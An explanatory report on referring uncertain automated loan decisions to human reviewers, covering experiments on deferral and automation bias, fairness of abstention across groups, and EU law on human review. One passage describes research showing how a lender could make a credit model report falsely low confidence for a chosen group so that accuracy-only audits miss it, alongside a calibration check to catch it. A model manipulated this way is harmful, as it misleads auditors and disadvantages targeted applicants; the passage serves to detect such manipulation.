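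Contradictory reasons are a separate warning sign from low confidence. If a model is very confident in a wrong decision but gives contradictory reasons for it, reviewers who see only low-confidence decisions will miss the error, even though it may be the kind people are best at correcting.

### The missing experiment

None of these lending studies selected cases for review because the model was uncertain.

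| Study | How cases reached a person | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues | At random, half of all applications | Software alone |
| Chen and colleagues | Every application | Calculated profit on the AI's terms |
| Costello and colleagues | Lenders chose which limits to adjust | Lenders without the slider |
| Woo and colleagues | At random, for verification | Similar borrowers without verification |
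| Wang, Zhang and Lu | People and the algorithm assessed loans together | People alone and the algorithm alone |

The car lender's results come closest to a test because they show how the gap between people and software changes as forecasts get harder. A direct test would randomly assign half the applications in the review band to reviewers and the other half to the software.

Such a test avoids much of the selective-labels problem. The lender compares the average profit per application in the two groups and counts a refused application in either group as zero, so it doesn't need to know whether refused applicants would have repaid.

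The test need not be very large. At a 10% default probability, the reviewer from the earlier cost example earns the invented lender $140 more per application than automatic approval does. Profits vary widely because a single default costs so much, so the lender would need about 1,300 applications in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to wait until the loans were repaid or defaulted.

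### Near the threshold in lie detection

One study outside lending, *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance* (Kleinberg and Verschuere, 2020), examined people's performance near a model's threshold. It collected written statements about people's plans for the coming week. Some writers told the truth, while others pretended that someone else's plan was their own. A model classified 325 statements by their use of language, and 586 people each judged five of the same statements.

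The model was right 69% of the time. People who judged without its help were right 50% of the time, and those who could freely overrule it were right 51% of the time. A third group, who could move the model's score by at most 10 points on a 100-point scale, were right 67% of the time. The researchers also looked separately at statements that the model scored close to 50%.

| Model's score | Statements | People alone | People who could overrule the model | People who could adjust it slightly | Model alone |
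|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48–52% | 27 | 52% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 45–55% | 101 | 47% | 49% | 53% | 56% |
| 40–60% | 180 | 53% | 55% | 59% | 62% |

People did not reliably improve on the model in any of these ranges. The 60% in the top row comes from only 27 statements, so although it looks promising, the true figure could be anywhere from 39% to 79%. In the wider ranges, people did slightly worse than the model, but these differences are also within the margin of error.

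The judges tended to believe what they read. When they could overrule the model, they caught only 25% of the lies, while the model caught 76%. They correctly accepted 76% of the true statements, so their two rates add up to 101%. A loan reviewer with the same rates would fall short of the 109% that the hypothetical lender needs and would approve three out of four future defaulters.

The study's relevance to loans depends on what the reviewer does. The judges were members of the public who read one short text about a stranger's plans and could not check anything or ask questions. A reviewer who compares a stated salary with a payslip has a much easier task, so the study is weak evidence against having reviewers check documents.

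Research on lie detection is relevant to interviews because an officer who has to decide whether a family's promise of support is sincere is doing something similar. Kleinberg and Verschuere cite research in which people relied on unsound signs of lying regardless of their training or expertise. A lender should therefore expect more from an interview that produces verifiable facts than from one that leaves the officer with a good impression.

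### Telling reviewers that the model is unsure

Experiments show that people can decide differently when a system refers an uncertain case to them. Calculations of how well people and software will do together often don't account for this, because they use decisions that people made before any software was involved.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether wildlife photographs from the Serengeti contained an animal. The researchers chose 80 photographs on which the model had deferred, selecting them so that its prediction was right for half. Each photograph came with a note that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, both or neither.

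People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% with only the deferral note. The researchers suspect that the note made people concentrate harder, but they did not measure how long people took. Under low-confidence review, a loan reviewer sees only deferred cases, so the note would appear on every file and might soon lose its effect.

Showing people the model's prediction lowered their average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. Compared with no message, the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on photographs the model had judged correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it had judged wrongly. The gain was smaller than the loss because people already did fairly well on the first group, which left less room for improvement.

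People and the model also made mistakes on the same photographs. Without seeing the model's prediction, people correctly judged 66.3% of the photographs the model got right but only 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than guessing. Volunteers who had labelled the wider collection were individually right about 96% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable, because the volunteers were different people and the experiment deliberately included many of the model's errors. They still show that a reviewer's overall accuracy can be a poor predictor of their accuracy on deferred cases.

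A lender has the strongest reason to hide the model's recommendation when an applicant is close to the cut-off. At a default probability of 9.5%, the invented lender expects to earn only $25 more by approving than by refusing, so a reviewer who doesn't see "approve" misses very little. At 5%, the difference is $250, and the reviewer should probably see the score.

A later experiment found that a deferral message can do harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of these. One group saw the AI's predictions for all three conditions. For the other group, the AI withheld the predictions most likely to mislead and displayed a message that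 the model "defers to you". The table covers only the predictions that were withheld or marked for withholding, nearly all of which were wrong.

| | No AI | Misleading prediction shown | Prediction withheld, with a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding bad predictions prevented the rise in unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. Some may have taken the message to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that they understood it did not mean this. Or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to the other conditions. The increase in missed treatments was 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools in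 practice and 2 points among those who had. This suggests that experience may help, but the two groups also differed in age and profession.

If a referral affected loan reviewers in the same way, they would overlook more future defaulters. Suppose the invented lender's reviewer stopped 49% of them instead of 60%. At a 10% default probability, the saving from a review would drop from $140 to about $90. Referrals could instead make reviewers refuse more applicants. Sargeant and colleagues warn that a lender's employee might refuse an applicant whom the model favours simply because of an unwarranted dislike of uncertain predictions. Nobody appears to have tested which reaction is more common among loan reviewers, so a lender should test the wording of its referrals before using it.

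When a model withholds some of its advice, people may also respond differently to the advice it gives. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions. One group was told that the AI would give advice only when its input seemed useful, and the AI then withheld advice on two decisions chosen at random. Everyone received sound advice on the last two decisions.

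People who rated their own financial skills highly followed that advice in 38.2% of decisions if the AI had always given advice, and in 53.3% if it had sometimes given none. Among the others, the figure fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, but the drop was not statistically significant. The self-rated experts seem to have found constant advice tiring, since they had to weigh each recommendation against their own view.

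Loan reviewers who receive only low-confidence cases never see the model's confident recommendations, so they could not benefit in this way. The result matters more for a lender whose staff also use the model on clear cases. Such a lender might benefit more from a good model by hiding its least confident recommendations from experienced staff.

### Automation bias, effort and fatigue

Automation bias can also undermine a review. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites Sele and Chugunova's finding that people who monitored an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. But it also cites evidence that workers on a child welfare hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

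Lee and colleagues ran an experiment at a selective US university. Two models of similar accuracy gave different scores to over 70% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random. Applicants were not meaningfully more likely to get in if the officer saw the higher score, even when the two scores were far apart.

Experienced reviewers evidently don't always follow an automated score. The university told its admissions officers to treat the score as a rough guide, and they also had essays and recommendation letters to read. Ignoring a score doesn't necessarily improve a decision, because the officer avoids the score's errors but also loses any useful information in it. This experiment could not show whether the officers decided well, because admissions decisions have no single right answer.

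Checking is also less rewarding when the AI is accurate. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which people make less effort as an AI improves, so a better AI can lead to worse joint results. Suppose a thorough check of a file takes 20 minutes. If the AI is wrong in one case out of five, a reviewer finds an error every 100 minutes on average. If it is wrong in one case out of 100, finding an error takes over 33 hours of checking, and most people's attention will drift well before then.

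By this reasoning, reviewing only low-confidence cases should keep people more alert than reviewing every case, because those are the cases where a check is most likely to matter. The advantage may be smaller in lending, where feedback is slow and even borderline applicants usually repay.

Fatigue is easier to observe. At the Zhejiang lender, officers added 0.23 percentage points less profit to loans they approved in the busiest hours of the day, and 0.38 points less around public holidays. These differences were reliable only after the company began to judge officers on defaults. Chen and colleagues suggest that careful decisions are more tiring. The differences are small, but reviewers are likely to be least accurate when a lender has the most uncertain cases to send them.

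Evidence from actual lenders points at least as much to overconfidence in human judgment as to excessive trust in AI. Most of the loans that the Zhejiang officers approved were ones the AI would have refused, and one officer told the researchers that "we have better judgement than the model". Arizona State University's article says that many banks consider it safest to trust the machine, but it gives no figures. A lender therefore needs to watch for reviewers who overrule the model too often as well as those who never do.

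Reviewers also differ in skill. Sargeant and colleagues note that a small subset of decision-makers can recognise when the model has too little data and then decide more accurately than it does, but that nobody has found a way to identify these people in advance. A lender can try to identify them afterwards if it assigns cases at random, as the Zhejiang company does. It should compare reviewers by profit per application assigned rather than by defaults, because a reviewer who refuses nearly everyone will have few defaults. For the invented lender, 100 borderline applications per reviewer would give a margin of error of about $190, more than the $140 that a good review saves. With 700 each, the margin would fall to about $70, enough to tell a very good reviewer from one who adds nothing.

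## Whether uncertainty-based review treats applicants equally

A review process that improves decisions on average can still improve them for one group of applicants and only delay them for another. The same confidence threshold can also send a much larger share of one group than another to a reviewer.

### How one threshold refers groups at different rates

Suppose half the applicants in each of two groups have a 2% chance of defaulting and half have an 18% chance. Members of one group have long credit histories, and the model predicts each applicant's risk correctly. Members of the other group have thin files, which don't contain enough information to separate the two risk levels, so the model gives them all the average, 10%. The invented lender reviews applications with a predicted risk between 5% and 16.4%, so it reviews everyone in the thin-file group and no one in the other, although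 the two groups are equally risky.

Missing information pulls estimates towards an average, so its effect on referrals depends on where that average lies. If half of each group had a true risk of 1% and half had 7%, everyone in the thin-file group would score 4% and be approved automatically, while half of the well-documented group would go to a reviewer. A group with complete files may also have a high referral rate because its members' true risks cluster around the cut-off.

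A shortage of training examples can have a similar effect in systems that learn when to defer. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where the rarer of two diagnoses made up 3.2% of the training images. When the system sent about a tenth of all images to a person, it sent between 38% and 48% of the images with the rarer diagnosis. In a test on tweets, removing training examples of one class raised that class's share of the deferred cases from about half to about 90%.

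These classes are outcomes rather than groups of people. In lending, the rarer outcome is usually default, and a lender may want more future defaulters reviewed. A demographic group with few past loans is also rare in the training data, but the study did not test whether deferral methods would also send its applicants to review more often.

Referral rates do not always differ between groups, and a difference is not always unfair. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined models that predict whether students will answer questions correctly and abstain on about 20% of cases. Abstention rates were 19–22% for every gender category, but rose from 15–18% in the younger school years to 22–29% in the older ones. The paper attributes the rise to harder mathematics and does not treat it as unfair. A lender can't use that defence as easily. An applicant may be hard to predict only because lenders turned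 away similar people in the past and so have no records of them.

An unbalanced set of referrals can also affect reviewers' accuracy. Pesenti and colleagues had 226 people each classify 150 galaxy images that a system had deferred. People who saw mostly one type of galaxy were less accurate on that type than people who saw an even mix, whichever type it was. They likely expected a more even mix and began to doubt correct answers, though this explanation comes from an exploratory analysis.

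A loan reviewer's cases are also unbalanced, because about 90% of applicants near the hypothetical lender's cut-off would repay. If reviewers expect more than 10% to default, they will refuse applicants who would have repaid, and the group with the highest referral rate will suffer most of those mistakes.

### Delay for both groups, better decisions for one

The invented lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups. It refers 100 from group A and 300 from group B for human review, all with a default probability of 10%, and each review takes five days. The reviewer can check group A's payslips, but group B's members earn cash from several employers and have nothing the reviewer can check, so the reviewer's decisions about them are no better than chance.

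| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants referred | 100 | 300 |
| Total days of waiting | 500 | 1,500 |
| Future repayers refused | 18 of 90 | 135 of 270 |
| Future defaulters approved | 4 of 10 | 15 of 30 |
| Lender's result compared with automatic decisions | $14,000 better | $12,000 worse |

Applicants referred for review all wait equally long, but only those in group A get better decisions. A manager who looks only at the total, a $2,000 gain for the lender, may conclude that the reviews work.

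Equal referral rates would not solve this problem. If the lender referred only 100 people from group B, it would still lose $4,000 on them and refuse half of the sound applicants among them. Group B applicants need reviewers who can verify their income another way, such as from bank deposits.

### The argument for selective friction

Sargeant and colleagues compare two designs for a lender whose staff decide every application with a model's help. Under selective abstention, the system hides the model's prediction from the loan officer when the prediction is highly uncertain. Under selective friction, the officer always sees the prediction, and a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones. A lender that refers low-confidence cases to staff can likewise show or hide the model's recommendation on those cases.

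Their argument for friction has six steps:

1. Predictions tend to be more uncertain for groups with sparse or inaccurate credit records, often because of past discrimination.
2. A single uncertainty threshold therefore leaves members of these groups to unaided human judgment more often than other applicants.
3. Those applicants wait longer, and their result depends more on which officer they get and on that officer's prejudices.
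4. Better accuracy may not make up for this, because the officer cannot see into the future any more than the model can.
5. An uncertain prediction still contains some information, and a warning may prompt the officer to examine the file more carefully.
6. Showing the prediction with a warning is therefore preferable to hiding it.

Sargeant and colleagues' conclusion is mainly legal. They think friction is easier to justify under British equality law, but they say its effect on the quality of decisions is uncertain. Their lender is hypothetical, and they did not measure referral rates or test either design on loan officers.

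The second step depends on how the lender measures uncertainty. The paper uses entropy, which for a default probability *p* is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is 1 when *p* is 50% but only 0.47 at the invented lender's 10% cut-off, so flagging cases by entropy misses the close decisions, just as flagging by the usual confidence score does. Groups with high estimated risk would then get the most flags, and these are not necessarily the groups with thin files.

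The fourth step is the weakest for lending, because an officer can ask for documents the model never had. The step is much more convincing when the officer has only the model's data.

The experiments on wildlife photographs and treatment decisions give reason to doubt the fifth step, because people made more mistakes when they saw the model's predictions than when the system withheld them. But the researchers had selected cases on which the model was often wrong, so a sound estimate for a borderline borrower might be more helpful.

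Friction can itself create inequality, because the yellow flag will appear more often on the files of the same groups. Sargeant and colleagues acknowledge that an officer under time pressure may take the flag as a mark against the applicant. They also cite research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which most decisions to overrule a model were either no better than random or favoured groups that already had an advantage.

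A lender can also control when the officer sees the prediction. The paper mentions systems that delay it or require an extra step to open it. An officer could record a provisional decision before seeing the model's estimate and confidence, and a final one afterward. The lender could then check whether officers change their decisions more often, or in a different direction, for some groups. This would take longer, and an officer might still stick to a prejudiced first impression.

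### When abstention widens accuracy gaps

In the best-known early study of unequal abstention, *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained models on five collections of images and text and let them abstain when their confidence was low. On the decisions the models kept, average accuracy rose for all five collections, but it rose little or even fell for the group that had the lowest accuracy to begin with.

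On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, when the model abstained on half of all cases, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst. When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of faces, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

For example, suppose a model is right about 90 of 100 people in one group and 40 of 100 in another. It abstains on the ten least certain cases in each group, half of which it would have got right. Its accuracy on the remaining cases rises to 94% in the first group (85 of 90) and falls to 39% in the second (35 of 90). Jones and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for confidence scores with certain regular patterns.

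The worst groups contained many confident errors, often because the model had learned a shortcut. One model was trained to detect fluid around the lungs in X-rays, and most patients with this condition in its data already had a chest tube to drain it. A model that relies on the tube will miss untreated patients. A similar shortcut could harm the man whose severance payment did not fit the bank's form, if a model learned that people with no recorded income rarely repay.

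Jones and colleagues define each group by both an attribute and the correct answer, such as patients who have the condition but no tube. The equivalent in lending would be young applicants who would repay, rather than all young applicants. They also did not measure what happened to the cases on which the models abstained. A group could do badly in the automatic decisions and still gain overall if good reviewers handled the rest.

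Later work supports the warning but doesn't show that the gaps always widen. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a set of standard tests for uncertainty and fairness, found that abstention lowered the error rate without making outcomes more balanced across demographic groups. Its effect on statistical parity, which compares the share of each group that receives a given prediction, was "chaotic". A lender therefore can't predict the effect on its applicants from published results.

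Abstention helped every group when Jones and colleagues first trained the model to be about equally accurate across groups. That training requires data on each person's group, which a lender may not have. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes other methods that build a fairness condition into the training or the rule for abstaining.

Even these methods can miss small groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out that researchers usually check fairness only for broad categories, and that confidence-based abstention affects small subgroups unevenly. A lender might find similar referral rates for men and women, and for young and old, but a much higher rate for young women. The paper proposes deciding uncertain cases in small subgroups consistently with the larger groups they belong to, instead of abstaining. This avoids extra referrals,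 but it could hide a real difference in risk that a reviewer might have found.

### Professionals who oversee a biased or a fair AI

Sargeant and colleagues' third step assumes that human prejudice affects the cases left to people. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment on lending and hiring to test how professionals' preferences combine with an AI's. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results.

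The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. For the lending task, each applicant received 100 points, which an imaginary investment turned into 300, and decided how many to return to the lender. For the hiring task, they added up numbers for five minutes. The researchers used the results to build two AI systems for each task. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and it favoured men and Germans. The "fair" AI did not use gender or nationality.

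Next, 1,411 banking and human resources professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. They were randomly assigned to have no AI (460), the fair AI (474) or the generic one (477). Those with an AI saw its grades for both applicants and learned whether it took gender and nationality into account. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed.

| Average points returned to the lender | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
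|---|---|---|---|
| By applicants whom banking professionals chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| By applicants whom the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

The average applicant returned 108 points, so the professionals did about as well as if they had chosen at random. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. The AI's advantage may be overstated because the researchers did not test it on a separate set of applicants.

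Without AI, the professionals as a whole slightly favoured women, choosing the woman about 54% of the time when two applicants differed only in gender. Bias differed between the two professions. Banking professionals did not discriminate by gender, nationality or age, but gave more weight to income.

The fair AI removed the preference for women. The generic AI replaced that preference with one for men and also led professionals to choose fewer Italians, according to the conference paper on the experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). The full report's breakdown suggests that the gender reversal came mainly from male professionals. German professionals were still biased against Italians when using the fair AI, even though it ignored nationality.

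The professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with AI as without it. Using a fair model therefore did not make the professionals fair, and their oversight did not cancel out the generic model's bias. The 13 professionals interviewed afterward tended to put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI.

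The professionals judged every pair, including those the AI was sure about, and could not ask applicants for more information. The experiment is good evidence that adding a person does not automatically remove discrimination, but it cannot show whether bias is stronger in borderline cases, where a reviewer can more easily justify either decision.

### Uncertainty as a pretext

A dishonest lender could use uncertainty-based review to turn away people it doesn't want without openly refusing them. It could label them "uncertain" and keep asking for more documents until they give up, and official statistics would show few refusals. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) describe this risk in *Confidential Guardian* and show that a company can make a model report low confidence for a chosen group without making its predictions less accurate, so an audit that checks only accuracy would miss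 the manipulation.

A proposed calibration check uses reference cases with known outcomes. If a model states 60% confidence for some applicants but is correct for 94% of them, its stated confidence is much too low. An auditor can use cryptography to confirm that the results come from the model the lender actually uses, without seeing how that model works. On a small credit model, this took less than half a second per case.

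The overall calibration error can hide the problem. In the researchers' credit test, the group with artificially low confidence made up 2.2% of the data. The overall expected calibration error rose from 0.009 to 0.029, which would still be below the 0.05 limit that *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* sets for its own credit model. In the range of confidence scores containing those applicants, the error was 0.114. Auditors should therefore check each range separately and, if possible, each group.

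A poor audit result does not prove bad intent, since models built in good faith are often badly calibrated. A good result is reliable only if the reference cases include enough people from the affected group. If the lender has always refused that group, the auditor may need data from elsewhere.

The check also covers only the confidence score. A lender with a perfectly calibrated model could still review one group's referred applications last, and only records of what happens after referral would show this.

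### What to measure for each group

The two groups in the earlier example show why a lender needs several measures. In the table, we assume that the software would have approved all the referred applicants.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Referral rate | 10% | 30% |
| Average wait per referred applicant | 5 days | 5 days |
| Reversal rate (reviewer departs from the software's decision) | 24% | 50% |
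| Default rate on loans approved after review | 5.3% | 10% |

Waiting times look equal here, but group B's members are three times as likely to have to wait. The lender should also count applicants who withdraw during a review, because otherwise a group whose members give up after a week will appear to have short waits.

A high reversal rate can mean that reviewers are correcting many errors or introducing many. Later repayment helps show which. The loans that reviewers approved in group B defaulted at 10%, the same rate as the whole referred group, so the reviewers had not picked out the safer applicants. In group A, they had cut the default rate by almost half.

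With only 76 approved loans in group A and 150 in group B, the difference in default rates has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, which is larger than the difference itself. Four times as many loans would reduce the margin to 3.5 points. A lender can reliably measure gaps in referral rates and waiting times much sooner, so it can investigate those while it waits for repayment data.

The lender should compare applicants with similar default probabilities, because a group's low default rate after review may mean either that reviewers held it to a stricter standard or that its members were less likely to default to begin with. To learn whether reviewers wrongly refuse one group more often, the lender would also have to approve a random sample of refused applicants from each group.

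Agreement with human reviewers is a poor substitute for outcomes such as loan repayment when checking whether decisions are fair. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes software that either approves requests for medical treatment or sends them to a person. The company checks whether the software's error rates differ between protected groups, and counts a decision as an error if it differs from the nurses' decision. If the nurses treated one group unfairly, software that made the same decisions would pass the check.

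Sargeant and colleagues recommend recording the model's confidence, the reason for a referral and whether the reviewer agreed with the prediction. A lender would also need to record the date of each step and the reviewer's identity. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) suggests showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. An individual reviewer's figures will be unreliable until that reviewer has decided hundreds of cases from each group.

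## What the law counts as human review

EU and UK law treat a loan refusal differently if a person really took part in the decision, and an employee's signature on the file does not prove that. In 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

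*Believing or doubting* (Barot, 2024), an article from the research lab of the French data protection authority CNIL, adds to these requirements that reviewers need enough time, because people who have to decide very quickly tend to follow the software. Employees may also find it risky to overrule the software if their employer treats the decision as the software's responsibility.

### Three employees and four tests

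Suppose a lender employs three people to check its automated refusals.

| | Signs every output | Sees only the score | Can ask for new documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Trained in credit | Trained in credit | Trained in credit |
| Information | The whole file, mostly unread | One number | The file and whatever the applicant sends |
| Time per case | 2.4 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes or more |
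| Authority to change the result | On paper | Yes | Yes |

The employee who signs every output gets through 200 files in an eight-hour day. That leaves no time to compare payslips with bank statements, so the employee's involvement is token even if the job description includes the power to overrule outputs.

The employee who sees only the score has enough time and real authority to change the decision, but no information that would justify changing it. If the screen shows a default probability of 17% and the cut-off is 10%, the employee can only accept the automated decision or guess.

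The employee who can ask for documents passes all four tests and could have found the severance payment that did not fit the German bank's form. The bank's risk analysts nearly fit this description, but its front-desk staff don't.

Even a thorough reviewer should confirm nearly every refusal of an applicant with a 90% default probability, so rarely disagreeing with the model doesn't prove carelessness. Borderline cases are better evidence of whether a reviewer is exercising judgment. The invented lender's reviewer, who stops 60% of future defaulters and approves 80% of future repayers, would approve about 76% of applicants whether the model puts their default probability at 9% or 11%. A reviewer who approves 98% of applicants at 9% and only 2% at 11% is effectively just following the score. No law prescribes this comparison, but a lender could use it as evidence that its reviews are real.

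### Article 22 and the Schufa judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) applied this article to credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the Schufa judgment. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after Schufa, a credit bureau, gave it negative information about her. She asked Schufa to give her its data on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. Schufa told her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy and would not disclose which factors it had used or their weights. It also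 argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

If the Court had accepted that argument, perhaps nobody would have had to explain the score to her. Schufa would have made no decision to explain, and the lender generally wouldn't know how Schufa had calculated the score.

The Court found that Schufa's scoring met all three conditions of Article 22:

- **A decision:** the term is broad enough to include calculating a person's probability of repayment.
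- **Solely automated:** Schufa's software calculated the score by evaluating personal data.
- **A significant effect:** the German court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases if the score is too low.

Producing a score is therefore itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 then fall on the credit bureau as well as the lender.

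Barot writes that the Court did not consider the bank employees' involvement meaningful because they always followed the score. The Court instead based its reasoning on how strongly the score influences the result. It did not mention employees in that reasoning or settle how carefully an employee must check a file.

The judgment concerned a bureau, a lender and an applicant. It is less clear whether a lender's own score counts as a separate decision when the lender's reviewer relies heavily on it. The lender in the HIIG study combines Schufa's score with its own records, so the effect of the outside score may vary between applicants. A low Schufa score determines the result for an applicant if it is enough to turn the light red, but it may not if income and spending can outweigh it.

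Article 22 prohibits solely automated decisions in principle, and the prohibition applies even if nobody complains. A company can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Where a company relies on the contract or on consent, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A national law that authorises such decisions must provide these safeguards too.

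The person is also entitled to an explanation. Agence Europe's *A clear explanation must accompany any decision* reports a second judgment, from 27 February 2025, about an Austrian phone company that refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to learn how the decision was made. Providing a complicated formula would not be enough, but explaining how different personal data would have changed the result could help. The refusal email in Kim's loan story gave this kind of explanation.

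### Refusals that nobody reviews

Suppose the invented lender receives 10,000 applications, and those in its review band have an average default probability of 10%.

| Default probability | Applications | Approved | Refused | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 6,500 | 6,500 | 0 | Software |
| 5% to 16.4% | 1,500 | 1,140 | 360 | Reviewer |
| Above 16.4% | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | Software |

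No human reviewed 2,000 (85%) of the 2,360 refusals. These are solely automated decisions, however carefully the lender handles the other 1,500 files. The lender needs one of the three legal grounds for these refusals and must let the applicants ask for human review.

The lender could argue that automation is necessary because it can't have people review every file at a price borrowers would accept. A critic could reply that the lender already employs people to decide applications and could hire more. The Schufa judgment did not resolve that dispute. Consent is also an uncertain basis if applicants who withhold it cannot get a loan.

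Barot is stricter about systems in which an algorithm chooses the cases that go to a person. This arrangement protects people from trusting the software too much, but the choice of cases is automated. According to Barot, such a system does not comply with the GDPR or the EU's AI Act without several further layers of human intervention. That seems too strict for the GDPR, which permits even fully automated decisions on one of the three grounds, if the safeguards are in place. But Barot is right that the lender cannot use the reviews inside the band to justify the refusals outside it.

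Giving applicants a right to request human review creates less work than reviewing every refusal. If one in 20 of the automatically refused applicants asks, the lender has 100 extra cases to review. These should go to someone like the employee who can ask for documents, because a person who only rereads the score would add nothing.

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. It wants to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier, according to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network European Digital Rights (EDRi), welcomed a draft compromise among member states that appeared to drop this change. In June 2026, Parliament was still working out its position and final negotiations had not begun, according to *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*, an article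 by the compliance software company iubenda. Lenders should therefore base their plans on the existing Article 22.

### The new right in consumer credit

*Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) gives loan applicants a broader right to human intervention than the GDPR does. The right applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data", even if a person made the final decision. The invented lender's software refused 2,000 applicants and its reviewer refused another 360, and all of them would have this right.

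Under Article 18 of the directive, applicants can:

- obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing
- express their own point of view
- request a review of both the assessment and the lending decision

A lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant without delay. If the assessment relied on automated processing, the lender must also say so and explain the right to human assessment and how to contest the decision.

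The result is a form of appeal review, the safeguard that made a large difference to fairness ratings in Kim's story. Rerunning the same software on new data would probably not satisfy the directive, because Article 18 describes the review as part of human intervention. But the article does not set a deadline for the review, require a different employee to carry it out, or require a person to examine uncertain cases before the first decision.

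The preamble to the Council of the European Union's text justifies the right to human review by the high stakes of access to credit and essential services. It adds that a review need not lead to a loan.

Other parts of Article 18 affect what a reviewer can do. Lenders must verify information, where necessary with independent documents, which is a reason to let reviewers request them. Lenders may not use health data or information from social networks. They also may not base an assessment only on credit history, which could help applicants who have little of it. A reviewer can approve a loan only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay. A lender that conducted the assessment badly can't later cancel the loan for that reason unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information.

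*Directive (EU) 2023/2225* excludes credit secured by a mortgage, so it would not apply to the couple on parental leave who wanted one.

The directive is also very new in practice. Member states had to pass national laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). According to Open Banking Tracker's *CCD2 Explained*, 23 of the 27 missed the first deadline, and trade associations asked for another year. Austria's Consumer Credit Act 2026 took effect on 20 November, according to *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026) by Handelsverband, the country's retail association. Two days later, Radar Digital's *BNPL in the EU* (2026) noted that implementation still varied between countries. An applicant generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private lender, so the new right depends on the national law.

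### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. It specifically mentions automation bias. Under Article 26, the company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A lender can hardly provide that support without giving its reviewers information and time.

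Neither article requires a person to decide every application. But both concern oversight of the whole system, so a reviewer who sees only the uncertain cases is not enough. Someone must also be able to notice when the software's high-confidence refusals are wrong. Randomly checking automatic decisions, and giving the checkers the power to suspend the model, would fit these duties better than reviewing more borderline cases.

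Lenders have longer to prepare than the original law allowed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties for systems of this kind until 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the postponed uses. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original deadline.

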